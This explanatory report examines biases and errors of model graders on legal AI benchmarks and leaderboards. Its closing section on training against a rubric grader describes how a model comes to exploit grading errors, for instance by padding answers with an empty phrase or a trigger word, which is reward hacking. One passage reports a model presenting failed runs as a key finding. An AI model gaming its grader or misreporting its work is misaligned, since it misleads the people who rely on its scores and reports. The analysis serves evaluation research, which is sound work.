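Two error rates show why. Sensitivity is the share of satisfied criteria that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. If a system truly satisfies a share p of the criteria,

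observed pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The second term is the false passes. Suppose two systems both truly satisfy 60% of the criteria, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. It wrongly passes 10% of system A's unsatisfied criteria and 25% of system B's:

- System A: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 61%
- System B: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 67%

B seems to be six points better. Even if B truly satisfied only 55% of the criteria, it would score 63.5% and still be ahead.

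Even when a grader makes errors at the same rates for every system, those errors shrink the gaps between systems' scores. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the Korean LEGIT study, GPT-4.1 mini passed 146 of the 151 issues that the first group of lawyers marked as covered, but also 85 of the 148 they marked as not covered. That gives a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.43, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4.

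A validation study on one system's answers can't show whether the error rates differ between systems. Chae and colleagues, for example, measured a sensitivity of 0.85 for the strict fire-safety grader, but they tested it only on answers by GPT-4o. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most evaluation pipelines for treating the grader's marks as the truth or applying rough corrections. Its method builds both of the grader's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers.

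### Order of presentation

In pairwise comparison, the order in which the grader reads the two answers can affect its choice. The usual test is to grade each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this and counted a pair as a tie if the grader's choice changed. This keeps the order effect from deciding a comparison, but it hides how large the effect is.

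Some teams tell the grader to ignore the order of the answers. One grading prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) instructs it not to let the order or length of the answers, or the names of the AI assistants, influence its decision. Reversing the order is safer because it doesn't depend on the grader following instructions.

Order bias distorts a ranking only if some systems appear in the favoured position more often than others, so randomising the order turns most of the bias into noise. Grading answers one at a time avoids the problem, which is why *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, scored each response in its own prompt. *BenGER* always gives its grader the task, the reference solution and the new solution in that order, so any effect should be about the same for every system.

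### Length

The best legal evidence on length comes from JudgmentBench, where about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answer was associated with that answer's length.

A rubric offers only partial protection, because a longer answer has more sentences that could satisfy a criterion, including by accident. If the café memo had an extra page of general remarks about what the supplier might argue, one of them could earn credit for the fourth criterion without warning the client of anything. Wordy systems would then have a higher false-pass rate than concise ones.

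A short reference answer can have the opposite effect. In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o tended to mark correct answers wrong because they gave more detail than the official ones. Wordiness might therefore raise a system's score on a rubric benchmark and lower it on one with short reference answers.

Length is also hard to separate from quality, since a longer memo may cover more of the relevant law. A clean test would be to add only repetition to an answer and check whether its mark changes.

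### Preference for a model's own answers

Models tend to give higher marks to their own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a strong model may write better answers and be right to prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) separated bias from justified preference by using tasks with checkable answers, and found that graders tended to favour their own answers even when these were objectively worse.

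*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether the same happens when graders mark single criteria as pass or fail. Twelve models answered the tasks, then graded their own and each other's answers. Each grader's self-preference ratio was its false-pass rate on its own answers divided by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Systems A and B above would give a ratio of 2.5 if B were also the grader.

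The first test used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were far enough above 1 to rule out chance. The second test used 177 programming problems, with each unit test as a criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on these problems, so the false-pass rate for other models, against which its ratio is measured, was probably very low.

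The third test was HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria. It is the closest of the three to legal work because many of its criteria need judgement. There was no answer key for these answers, so the team used the majority vote of five large models from different families as the standard. The table shows how many points out of 100 each grader added to or took from a system's score compared with that vote, after correcting for the grader's general strictness:

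| Grader | Gemma 3 27B's answers | Llama 4 Maverick's answers | GPT-5's answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 | +4.1 | −7.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | −0.2 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | −2.6 | +2.5 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +1.5 |

GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet a bonus of 2.0, so its advantage over Claude, which determines their ranking, grew by only 2.6 points. Claude gave GPT-5 a slightly larger bonus than it gave itself. The largest distortion in the table involves Gemma, which did not overrate itself but marked GPT-5 down heavily. Replacing Gemma with GPT-5 as the grader would increase GPT-5's lead over Gemma by almost 14 points.

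These figures measure disagreement with a panel of models, not with doctors, and GPT-5 may sometimes have been right about its own answers when the panel was wrong. But the panel may share some of the bias, because four of its five model families are in the table or closely related to models in it. Pombal and colleagues think this makes their estimates too low.

Graders may favour their own text because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Models may also favour any text that seems familiar, whoever wrote it. The team found that self-preference was less strongly linked to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. Style seems to play a part as well. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reduced self-preference by rewriting different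 models' answers in the same style.

The author's name seems to matter less. *The Quiet Bundling* gave two coding agents 25 pieces of code to grade, with randomly assigned author labels. Claude graded code labelled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally, and both agents gave slightly higher marks to code labelled as human. Hiding the system's name, as Magis-Bench does, may therefore remove little of the bias in legal benchmarks, because the grader still reads the text.

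Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. *Beyond the Surface* also found self-preference in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, perhaps because the grader sees its own answer next to a competitor's. Within rubrics, criteria that deduct points for faults were more vulnerable to this bias than those that award points. This matters for legal rubrics such as Harvey's and PRBench's, which use deductions. A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

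To avoid self-preference, Enguehard and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers for LeMAJ and another to grade them. This is a weak safeguard, since graders can also favour other models from the same family. Gemma graders, for instance, tended to overrate the smallest Gemma model. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median score of three graders from different developers. This limits the effect of one unusually generous or harsh grader, but not of a bias that two of them share.

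### Better work by humans

A model grader's preference for AI answers over human ones doesn't prove bias, since the law professors in the Stanford study also preferred the AI answers. Stronger evidence of bias comes from cases where people have already established that the human work is better.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work that its own staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of employees. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, and all of the work would have needed revision or been rejected. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

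This could be self-preference, or the models may have failed to detect what made the human work better. Either way, a grader with this fault would underrate people in any comparison with AI systems. In *BenGER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded model-written solutions more leniently than human-written ones, which would give AI systems an undeserved advantage of more than 11 points over people, though the benchmark's main grader showed no such gap.

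### Leniency

The clearest legal examples of leniency come from the Korean study above and the Polish exam, where Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave high marks to three failed papers. Leniency can be hard to notice when most answers are good.

In *LeMAJ*, Enguehard and colleagues compared their method with two off-the-shelf measures of relevance that ran on the same model. On the LegalBench questions, the off-the-shelf measures matched the lawyers' rating for 45% and 41% of answers, compared with 35% for their method. The off-the-shelf measures seemed more accurate because they gave almost every answer a nearly perfect score, and many answers deserved one. But their correlations with the lawyers' ratings were only 0.08 and −0.13, compared with 0.35 for LeMAJ. Since the model was the same, the leniency must have come from the grading procedure.

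### Confident tone and formatting

Krumdick and colleagues note that earlier research has shown that features such as tone, length and order bias model graders. A confident, well-organised answer looks as if its writer knows the law, and a grader that relies on this impression will miss the answer's errors. In JudgmentBench, surface features such as headings helped predict GPT-5.4-mini's choices, but this doesn't show that headings caused those choices, because better answers may also have had more headings.

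A researcher can test a grader directly by changing one thing at a time. In the café memo, a researcher could change "19 days" to "31 days", which would make the memo wrong, so it should fail the second criterion. The researcher could then restore the number and add headings, and the memo should get the same marks as the original. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which graders failed the first kind of test because their marks did not respond to edits that should have mattered. It also cites evidence that graders accept claims that the cited passage does not support, which is a serious fault in law.

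Tone is harder to test because it can be part of the legal content. "The termination is plainly invalid" and "the termination is probably invalid" are different pieces of advice. If the law is unsettled, the first is worse, and a grader that rewards confidence would reward a legal mistake.

Text without substance can also sway some graders, so *GPBam* includes a control answer that only repeats the facts of the case.

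### Closeness to the reference answer

A reference answer shows the grader what to look for, but it can also make the grader penalise good answers that take a different approach. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that references improved grading when only one answer was acceptable and worsened it when several were. The study used only two datasets, one of summaries and one of questions and answers, and no human checked the scoring. Its result does fit the legal evidence, though. *BenGER* found more disagreement between graders and reviewers on solutions that reached their result in a different way.

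This bias can change rankings. If a professor's solution follows the prevailing academic view, a system that usually does the same will gain an advantage over one that prefers the courts' view, even if both views are defensible.

The reference can also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. They then edited correct references to lead to a false result and tested how this affected grading. With the wrong references, the graders' agreement with human experts fell to a kappa of 0.21, below the 0.46 with no reference and the 0.69 with correct human references.

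Graders don't always follow the reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different ones and found that grading became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the grader had learned in training. This matters for legal benchmarks because law changes often. If parliament extends a notice period from 30 days to 60 after the grader has been trained, the correct reference answer becomes 60, but the grader might still accept 30 from a system trained on the old law.

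### Errors the grader would make itself

A grader that doesn't know the law may not notice when an answer gets it wrong. *No Free Labels* measured how much this matters in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts, along with reference answers. They and other annotators then marked 1,200 answers that six models gave to these questions and to some from MT-Bench, counting an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake. The study compared these marks with those of five model graders.

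GPT-4o's agreement with the experts depended heavily on whether it could answer the question itself. When it had to choose which of two answers was correct, using its own solution as the reference, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

Expert references helped the graders a great deal. On a subset of the questions, their kappa for questions they could not answer themselves rose from 0.22 without a reference to 0.57 with a human-written one. This was still below the 0.74 they reached with a human-written reference on questions they could answer. With a good reference, even a small model could grade better than GPT-4o did without one. However, each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check.

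All of these graders date from 2024, and current models can answer many more questions. But benchmark designers also write harder tasks as models improve, and the tasks that best separate the leading systems probably include some the grader can't solve. In the October tests at Epoch AI, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that would make the same mistake might give credit for that finding.

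Shared mistakes can look like self-preference. If a system and its grader make the same mistake about a statute, the grader will pass the system's wrong answers and fail different wrong answers from another system, even if it can't recognise its own writing. This may explain part of GPT-5's ratio of 20 on programming problems. Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's errors were harder to spot, and its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty bands with usable data. But they measured difficulty by how well all twelve graders did, so an error that only GPT-5 tends to miss would not count as difficult.

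### Rankings that survive a change of grader

In *BenGER*, five other graders ranked the 12 systems in almost the same order as GPT-5.4-mini had. If these biases were large and different in every grader, the rankings should have differed much more. The agreement is good evidence that no single grader's biases determine the broad order.

A ranking can stay the same under every grader and still be wrong, because graders often make the same mistakes and may all overrate the same systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench. Three general-purpose models repeated 56% of those errors, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

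A stable overall ranking is also weak evidence for the order of neighbouring systems. On *BenGER*'s 581 published exam cases, GPT-5.4-mini, acting as grader, scored GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.7 points. On the 15 new cases, it scored Opus 4.7 higher by 2.7. The other five graders re-scored only the new cases, so nobody has checked whether GPT-5.4-mini favoured OpenAI's models on the larger set. There is no sign that it did, but a bonus of just over 1.7 points would be enough to reverse the order of the two systems on that set, and GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points on HealthBench.

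## How grading errors add up in a leaderboard score

Even a grader bias of one or two points can decide a ranking when a benchmark gives credit for a task only if every criterion passes, because wrongly failing one criterion then removes all credit for the task.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark works this way. According to Grupen and colleagues, an AI system gets a short instruction and a folder of client documents for each task, and must produce finished work such as a memo. At launch, the benchmark had 75,000 criteria across 1,250 tasks, or about 60 per task. In one task, a partner asks for a report on a fictional $458 million takeover, covering contracts whose terms change when the company is sold. The rubric has 57 criteria on nine issues hidden in the documents. One criterion requires the report to state that an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after the sale.

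Harvey argues that a report finding eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missing issue could change the economics of the deal or surface after closing. Harvey also sells legal AI, so it could benefit from a rule that makes every general-purpose model look unfinished. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) puts the company's recent valuation at $11 billion. But Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently adopted the same rule in *Legal Research Bench* for 413 questions of US law.

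The rule makes sense only if every criterion is essential. The attorneys who wrote the *Legal Research Bench* rubrics judged each criterion necessary for a correct answer. Harvey's rubrics check formatting choices as well as facts and conclusions, so a report with a layout flaw could get the same failing score as one that missed a deal-breaking clause.

### One wrong mark in sixty

Suppose a grader randomly marks a share *a* of satisfied criteria as unmet. A perfect answer to a task with *n* criteria then passes with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With 60 criteria and an error rate of 1%, the probability is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%.

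| Satisfied criteria wrongly failed | Perfect answers that pass, 10 criteria | 60 criteria | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 74% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 30% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 1% |

The same errors barely lower the criterion pass rate, which falls from 100% to 99% at an error rate of 1%. To pass 95% of perfect answers on all 60 criteria, a grader could wrongly fail only about one satisfied criterion in 1,170.

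Wrongful passes don't build up in the same way, because an answer that misses one criterion passes overall only if the grader wrongly passes that criterion and correctly passes the other 59. With a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 1%, this happens 5.5% of the time. If 30% of a system's answers are perfect and another 30% miss one criterion, its measured all-pass rate is about 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.055 = 18%.

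Error rates that differ between systems distort scores much more under this rule than under partial credit. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of system A's satisfied criteria and 2% of system B's, perfect answers pass 55% of the time for A and 30% for B, so a one-point difference in error rates produces a 25-point gap in pass rates.

Adding graders doesn't necessarily help. The main leaderboards for Harvey's benchmark let each grader decide whether the whole task passes and then average those decisions. With two or three graders that each wrongly fail 1% of satisfied criteria, perfect answers still average 55%. If three graders instead voted on each criterion, a satisfied criterion would fail only if at least two of them made the same mistake. Perfect answers would then pass 98% of the time, or less often if the graders tend to make the same mistakes.

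Another remedy is to tolerate a few misses. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, also reports how often a system misses at most one or two criteria. With a false-fail rate of 1%, 98% of perfect answers are marked with at most two misses. But an answer with two real omissions also passes, and those may be the ones the client cares about.

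### 96.3% of criteria, 27.1% of tasks

On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard that uses 120 of Harvey's tasks withheld from developers. The model satisfied 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks. If it had an independent 96.3% chance of satisfying each criterion, it would pass a task with 60 criteria about 10% of the time (0.963⁶⁰).

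The system did better than that probably because its failures came in clusters. At 96.3%, an average of 2.2 criteria fail per task. If those failures were spread evenly, almost every task would fail, but when several fall in the same task, other tasks can pass. Harvey's rubrics make such clusters likely. In the takeover task, each issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action, so a system that overlooks one contract will fail most of the criteria for that issue.

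The 10% figure also depends on every task having exactly 60 criteria. *RRSI* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve their own harness, used 160 of Harvey's tasks with 20 to 100 criteria each. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, and each criterion still had an independent 96.3% chance of passing, the all-pass rate would be 25%. If lengths were spread evenly between 20 and 100, it would be 15%. Differences in task difficulty also concentrate the failures in fewer tasks.

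In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov and colleagues found that the all-pass rate across 13 models was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more. Questions with longer rubrics may also be harder, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, splitting one criterion into three makes a question harder to pass without changing the legal work it requires.

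The two measures can also rank systems differently. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max (95.6% against 95.7%) but passed more tasks (25.0% against 21.3%). Either Muse Ember's failures were concentrated in fewer tasks, or its higher pass rate was due to chance.

### How much 120 tasks can tell

Even with perfect grading, a score from 120 tasks is only an estimate of how a system would do on others like them. Its standard error is

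√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.271 × 0.729 / 120) = 0.041

or about four points. Vals AI draws its error bars at one standard error, which covers the true value only about two times in three. A 95% interval for Gemini 4 Argon is about twice as wide, from 19% to 35%.

Muse Ember came second with 25.0%, two and a half tasks behind the leader. Half tasks occur because two graders can disagree. This gap is far too small to show which system is better. The leader's score was also the highest of 44 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it a little.

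All systems attempt the same tasks, so a fairer comparison of two systems counts only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. Drozdov and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which checks whether the split between those tasks is more uneven than chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 42.9% to 40.0%. It passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed and failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed, a split that chance could easily explain (p = 0.17). Even with 413 questions, only two of the twelve pairs of neighbouring systems on that leaderboard differed clearly.

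Those two models had different results on 22% of the questions. If the top systems on Harvey's tasks differ about as often, a lead on 120 tasks has to be about 8.4 points to be significant. Gemini 4 Argon was 7.5 points ahead of the system in eighth place, so the data do not clearly separate it from any of the next seven systems.

Harvey's own first results need the same caution. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.1% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. All five scores are multiples of 1/240, which is consistent with two graders each scoring 120 tasks. Harvey divided the practice areas into three equal groups, found a different leader in each and concluded that no single model is best for legal work. GPT-5.5 led one of the groups, but with 120 tasks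 and two graders it would have passed the equivalent of only two and a half tasks across all three. The conclusion may be true, but these data barely support it. It also suits Harvey, whose platform offers other companies' models.

The same post reports that systems that revised a draft after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average, and systems that searched the files scored 0.3 points higher. The five all-pass rates average about 4%. At that level, telling a 0.3-point difference from chance would take roughly 34,000 runs with file searching and 34,000 without. The 1.5-point difference would take about 1,400 runs with revision and 1,400 without.

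More tasks would reduce the standard error. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 contract tasks to the public part of the benchmark. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, another leaderboard, now lists 1,749 public tasks and a top score of 27.4%. With that many tasks, the standard error would be about one percentage point. But the rubrics are public too, so developers can practise on them.

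### Different boards, different winners

Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have all published scores on the private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes the company's first version, from July, which a second version has since replaced.

| Version | Model graders | Harness | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Several model families, averaged | Harvey's | Claude Opus 4.7, 7.1% |
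| Artificial Analysis v1.0, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own | Claude Fable 5, 14.2% |
| Vals AI v1.1, November 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | Harvey's, with changes | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis v1.1, late 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged | Its own | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% |

In the summer, two of the versions gave similar scores to the only system they can be compared on, Claude Fable 5. A Harvey post collected on Backlist's *@harvey* (2026) gave it 13.3%, and Artificial Analysis gave it 14.2%. The difference is one task out of 120.

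The two latest boards disagree much more. Meta's Muse Wonder beats OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 7.5 points on one and loses by 5 points on the other. Differences between the graders probably don't explain this. The boards share no graders, yet both panels found that Muse Wonder satisfied more criteria, by 1.4 points on the Vals AI board and 1.3 points on the other.

A more likely cause is an extra rule that gives no credit for a task if the answer contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis now checks each document against the task's source files to find these. Muse Wonder averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per task, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06.

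A rough calculation shows how much this rule could explain. If hallucinations fall on tasks at random, at an average of *h* per task, a share e⁻ʰ of tasks has none. For Muse Wonder, that is 41%. Multiplying its Vals AI score of 23.8% by 0.41 gives 9.8%, and its actual score on the other board is 10.0%. The table repeats this for every system in the top 15 of the Artificial Analysis board that Vals AI also tested:

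| System | Vals AI score | Material hallucinations per task | Expected score with the extra rule | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 0.05 | 11.5% | 11.1% |
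| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 0.09 | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Seven of the nine estimates are within two points, but the calculation fails for Qwen 4 Max and Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are so noisy that the fit is partly luck. Even so, the calculation suggests that the scoring rule changed the ranking of these systems more than the choice of graders did.

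The extra rule also catches errors that the rubrics miss. Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other system in that top 15, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task.

Other differences remain. The first version from Artificial Analysis used its own instructions for both the systems and the grader, left out Harvey's scripts for producing Word and PowerPoint files, and required exact file names where Harvey accepted near matches. A good memo saved under a slightly wrong name could therefore pass on one board and fail on another. Astra for Law has a built-in legal search index, while Vals AI switches off internet access. Scores can also measure different things. *RRSI* reports the share of all criteria passed, so a task with 100 criteria counts five times as much as one with 20.

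To isolate the effect of the graders, someone would have to give the same finished documents to each panel, as *BenGER* did with its exam answers. There seems to be no published equivalent for Harvey's tasks.

### Seventeen criteria that no answer could satisfy

Between the first and second versions of the Vals AI board, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Seventeen bad criteria out of roughly 7,000 would hardly matter under partial credit, but under the all-pass rule, each one makes a whole task impossible to pass unless a grader marks that criterion as met by mistake.

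How much the 17 lowered scores depends on how they were spread across tasks, which Vals AI doesn't report. If they were in 17 different tasks, the highest possible score was 86%, and a system that would otherwise score 27% would have scored about 23%. If they were all in one task, the highest possible score was 99%.

Some faults were in the software that passed documents to the graders. Lawyers often propose changes to a contract as a redline, with insertions and deletions marked in the text. Vals AI found that the graders could not see these tracked changes and so could not check the criteria that depended on them. It fixed the fault, and a later update also made comments in Word files visible. A lawyer reading the same files in Word would have seen both the changes and the comments. Such faults produce clusters of wrong marks that better graders would not have prevented.

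The second version also changed how the criterion pass rate is calculated. Previously, a criterion counted as passed only if both graders passed it. The board now averages the two graders' pass rates. If each grader passes 96% of criteria and they disagree on 3%, the old rule gives 94.5% and the new one 96%. This 1.5-point increase occurs without any change in the answers and is larger than the gap between first and sixth place on this measure.

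These repairs improved the benchmark, but they make it hard to measure progress over time. The top score rose from 7.1% on Harvey's board in May to 27.1% on the Vals AI board in November. Better models surely account for some of the rise, but changes to the tasks, harness and graders may all have contributed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.0% in November, far below the 13.3% and 14.2% of the earlier Claude Fable 5. The newer model may be worse at these tasks, or part of the new setup may not suit it.

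Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both warn readers not to compare scores from their old and new versions. Vals AI also reran every model, which is the right response because it makes the scores within the new version comparable. To link the versions, a leaderboard could run a few unchanged models on both and publish both sets of scores. Any shift larger than sampling error would then come from the revision.

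### Graders that no lawyer has checked

No published study appears to compare these graders' marks on Harvey's tasks with lawyers' marks. Nagl, whose literature search ran to October 2026, lists the benchmark among those that publish no agreement figures. Artificial Analysis tested its first grader, but against a panel of other models. Its second version refers to Harvey's studies with legal professionals, but those studies examined which outputs lawyers prefer, not whether the graders mark criteria correctly.

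The closest evidence comes from *Legal Research Bench*, in which three attorneys and three model graders marked 341 criteria in 45 answers. Two of the models have also graded Harvey's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for Vals AI and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Artificial Analysis. In this study, both were too strict, passing about 61% of the criteria, while the attorneys passed 67.7% by majority vote. Drozdov and colleagues report wrongful fails as a share of all criteria, which understates how often the models failed criteria that the attorneys passed. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly failed 15% of those criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly failed 14%. The team chose GPT-5.4 as its grader because its errors were more balanced, but it still wrongly failed 10%.

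The attorneys often disagreed with one another, so some of these "errors" may be defensible marks. In 86.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 also agreed with the attorneys' majority on whether the whole answer passed. That rate is reassuring for a benchmark with about nine criteria per question, but it is little evidence about one with sixty.

The error rates must be much lower on Harvey's tasks. If a grader wrongly failed 15% of satisfied criteria, no system could get a criterion pass rate much above 85%, but the leaders are at 96%. Assuming the two Vals AI graders pass satisfied criteria at least as often as unsatisfied ones, they wrongly fail at most 3.7% of satisfied criteria on average when grading Gemini 4 Argon's answers.

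Even within that limit, the true share of perfect answers can be far from the measured score. If the graders wrongly fail 1% of satisfied criteria at random and never wrongly pass one, a measured 27% means that about half of the answers were perfect. If they never wrongly fail a criterion but pass 30% of unsatisfied ones, a system could score 27% with only 16% perfect answers, provided that another 30% of answers missed one criterion and 20% missed two.

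Lawyers could narrow this range without grading the whole benchmark. At 60 criteria per task, the 120 tasks have 7,200 criteria, and each grader failed Gemini 4 Argon on only about 270 of them. A few lawyers could review all of those fails to count how many were wrong, then check a sample of the roughly 6,900 passes.

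## Training against a model grader: how score and quality come apart

A model grader's mistakes can distort a benchmark's published scores. When developers use the same marks to train a system, the mistakes can also change how the system writes.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that received higher rewards. In mathematics and programming, software can often calculate the reward by checking the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early proposal to use rubrics where no such check exists. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that developers now use rubrics this way in fields including law.

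### One training step

A common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. With a rubric, it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. A model grader marks each answer against the task's rubric. The share of criteria it passes, usually weighted by importance, becomes the answer's reward.
3. A formula converts each reward into an advantage, which shows how much better or worse the answer did than the others in its group.
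4. An update to the model makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The process then repeats with new tasks.

For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with its peers. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

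Suppose a model in training writes four memos for the café chain, and the four criteria have equal weight. The grader's one mistake is to pass Memo 2 on the fourth criterion, the warning about a breach by the client, because the memo says the supplier "could take issue" with the termination.

| Memo | Criteria truly met | Correct advantage | Criteria the grader passes | Advantage used in training |
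|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: spots the problem with clause 14 | 3 | +1.41 | 3 | +0.90 |
| 2: adds "could take issue" | 2 | 0 | 3 | +0.90 |
| 3: same advice as Memo 2, without the phrase | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.30 |
| 4: only sets out clause 9 | 1 | −1.41 | 1 | −1.51 |

Memos 2 and 3 are equally useful to the client, but the update makes Memo 2 more likely and Memo 3 less likely. Memo 2 also gets as much credit as Memo 1, even though Memo 1 is better. The advantage applies to every word of a memo, so the update makes the empty phrase more likely along with the sound advice around it.

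The mistake matters even more when the answers are otherwise equally good. If all four memos truly met two criteria, correct marks would give every memo an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing. With the same mistake, Memo 2 would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the model would learn only to add the phrase.

### Why training is harsher than testing

A validation study checks the grader on a fixed set of answers. *BenGER*, for example, used 45. Suppose a phrase makes the grader score an answer too high, but appears in only one answer in 1,000. A sample of 45 then has about a 96% chance of not containing it.

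Training involves far more answers. One of the medical training runs described below used 16 answers to each of 12,519 questions and went through the questions five times, or about a million answers in total. The phrase would appear about 1,000 times even if training did nothing to spread it, and training does spread it because it usually raises an answer's reward. In effect, training searches for answers that the grader scores wrongly, even if no one intends it.

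A model can learn to exploit a grading error only if something in its answers reliably triggers that error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, the rewards were reversed at random for 40% of the questions. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. In another, the grader wrongly passed any answer that contained a particular word, which the model could learn to use. After training, the model got 0.6% of its arithmetic answers right, compared with 85.6% under correct grading.

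Plesner and colleagues found a similar tolerance for random grading errors in programming. They reversed all the test results for a random 20% of answer groups, and the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results, though the margin of error allows for a larger loss. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn to exploit a consistent error. When they replaced the tests with a model grader, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a large grader and to 0.704 with a small one. Each of those two results comes from a single run, but they suggest that whether imperfect grading is "good enough", as the study's title puts it, depends on the grader.

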